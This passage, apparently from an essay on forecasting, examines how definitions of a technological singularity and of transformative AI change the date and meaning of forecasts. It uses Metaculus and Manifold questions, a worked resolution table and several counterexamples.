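Requiring all three criteria has the odd result of excluding the slow climb, which ends with machines far more intelligent than any person but involves no acceleration. The definition also covers two very different outcomes, so meeting it would not show which kind of singularity had happened. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which writers often treat as a threat to human existence, from one in which people amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease and ageing.

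### Strict, loose and easy to measure

Suppose the five criteria are met in 2028, 2035, 2041, 2050 and 2090. A definition that requires any one of them would date the singularity to 2028, one that requires three would date it to 2041, and one that requires all five would date it to 2090. Requiring all five makes a false alarm unlikely, but by 2090 it may be too late for the result to inform any decisions. Requiring only one leaves time to prepare, but it would also count a failure of forecasting during a long war as a singularity.

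A definition that requires lasting change makes this delay worse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, consider "practically irreversible" change essential to any transformation. They mean a change that no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. This requirement is a sensible way to separate historic change from fashion, but it gives poor warning because it is met only once it is too late to go back.

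Choosing something easy to measure causes a different problem. The tests for general AI on Metaculus are fairly precise, but people keep finding that they wanted something else. Four tests originally defined "artificial general intelligence" there, but the site now calls a system that passes them only "weakly general". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) set harder tests. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money betting market on Manifold, then asked whether a system could pass those too without deserving the name. Its author worried that a rigid model that couldn't create truly new abilities for itself might pass. The market put the chance that the tests were too weak at 76%, but it had only seven traders, so this figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

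### A worked example

The following criteria are only an illustration, with invented thresholds. They require that machines surpass people and that at least one other sign be present. They leave out the merger of people and machines, which is more about who takes part in the singularity.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A technological singularity happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2045 (UTC) |
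| Essential measure | One AI system does better than a team of leading specialists on at least 8 of 10 unpublished tasks in each of 20 fields of intellectual work |
| Growth sign | World output in a calendar year, after inflation, is at least 30% above that of the best earlier year |
| Self-improvement sign | With no people doing AI research, the computing power needed to train a system of fixed ability falls by a factor of 243 in a year |
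| Forecasting sign | The prediction horizon falls below a quarter of its ten-year average in six of eight fields for three years in a row, even for people who use AI |
| Joint window | At least one sign appears within five years of the essential measure |
| Judge | Nine people without a financial interest in AI, whom three national academies choose in 2027 |
| Evidence | Published statistics and tests that the judges run; company announcements don't count |
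| Disputes | The judges decide by majority vote within six months; a sign without published data counts as absent; if nobody runs the tests, the claim is void |

The factor of 243 is 3⁵, or five years of progress at one tripling a year. The rule on evidence is stricter than the one in the older copy of the Metaculus question, which accepts a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers and leaves disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author picks.

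One strong counterexample meets the criteria by coincidence. Suppose an AI passes the tests in 2035, but people use it only to do office work more cheaply. Two years later, a world war breaks out and makes forecasts unreliable until 2040. The essential measure and one sign would then have occurred within five years of each other, so the judges would have to announce a singularity, even though AI had hardly changed history and had nothing to do with the war.

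The copied minds are a counterexample in the other direction. Their economy grows 4,096-fold in a year, which must be one of the greatest changes in history. But the judges have to say there has been no singularity, because each copy only ties with the person it came from and no single copy masters all 20 fields.

Dropping the forecasting sign removes the coincidence, because a war can't lift world output 30% above its previous peak or automate AI research. The essential measure can also require that software of any kind, including copies of people, does at least as well as the specialists at a tenth of their cost. Copied minds should pass this test, since wages fall along with the price of computers in Hanson's model.

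The revised definition counts the copied minds as a singularity and rejects the other four futures. Vinge would disagree about three of the five. He would call the copies only "weakly superhuman" because they are just faster, and he would say that the desk work and slow climb futures do produce the superhuman minds he considered essential. To satisfy him, the definition would have to drop the requirement for a sign and stop counting the copies as a singularity.

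### Dropping the word

Elias, in a blog post, calls the term "singularity" "imprecise and unhelpful" and suggests considering many separate transitions instead, such as the move from biological to software minds, rising inequality and the risk of war. Elias sees no single cause behind them. Elias also proposes defining an event as the point at which technology could continue and improve if all people disappeared. Nobody can run that experiment, but a chip factory that supplied and repaired itself for a year would be partial evidence.

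The best-developed alternative is transformative AI, a term that Karnofsky explained for Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which an AI qualifies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
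- It could do, without help and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might.

This definition avoids the argument about whether machines surpass people at everything. An AI that lacked many human abilities would still qualify if it transformed a few important sciences. It also wouldn't have to replace people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that transformative AI could complement human workers at some tasks.

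But the new term also has two definitions that can disagree. If desk work earns more than half of the world's wages, the AI in the desk-work future fits the detailed definition but not the rough one, because an economy that still grows by 3% a year hasn't gone through anything like the industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other and that both leave room for judgement.

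In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition of transformative AI think it means the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers talk about, which is usually a much smaller change. To show the scale of change he meant, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The original industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

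Writers have also changed the definition. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes a version from Epoch AI researchers that includes AI that would cause such a change "if deployed widely". Under this wording, a system that its developers kept in the laboratory could count as transformative even though nothing outside had changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to make the term clearer by distinguishing three levels of transformation. Their historical examples range from nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy, through electricity, which changed most of daily life, to the industrial revolution.

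Forecasters can also avoid general terms and ask only about particular events. Manifold's *AI singularity props* lets people bet separately on whether, before 2027, Google DeepMind will announce that it has achieved AGI, and whether the United States and China will sign an agreement to restrict frontier AI research. Both questions are easy to judge, but the DeepMind question tests what the company is willing to announce, which may have little to do with what its systems can do.

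### The case for one name

A single name draws attention to whether these events happen together. Suppose a panel gives each of the five criteria a 30% chance of being met. From these forecasts alone, the chance that all five are met could be anything from 0 to 30%, and the chance that at least one is met could be anything from 30 to 100%. Anyone who wants to know the chance of one large, joint change has to ask about it directly, and needs a name for it.

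*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also gives a reason to expect such a change. It argues that most definitions of the singularity are compatible and emphasise different aspects of similar phenomena. It traces these phenomena to the process by which existing inventions combine into new ones, which advanced AI could drive without people. If that is right, a list of separate forecasts would leave out the cause that the predicted events share.

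Historians have a similar reason to keep the name "industrial revolution". No single measure defines it, but steam power, factories and rapid population growth changed the world together, and giving them one name leads people to ask why they coincided. However, historians could see that these changes belonged together before they had to agree on a definition, while nobody has seen the five criteria met together.

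Forecasters could still check whether they expect the changes to happen together. They could ask one group for the chance of explosive growth by 2045, and another for the same chance on the assumption that machines surpass people at all intellectual work by 2040. If the answers were 30% and 70%, as in the linked example, the forecasters would expect a joint change that deserves a name. If both answers were about 30%, Elias would have the better case, and forecasting the changes separately would lose no information.
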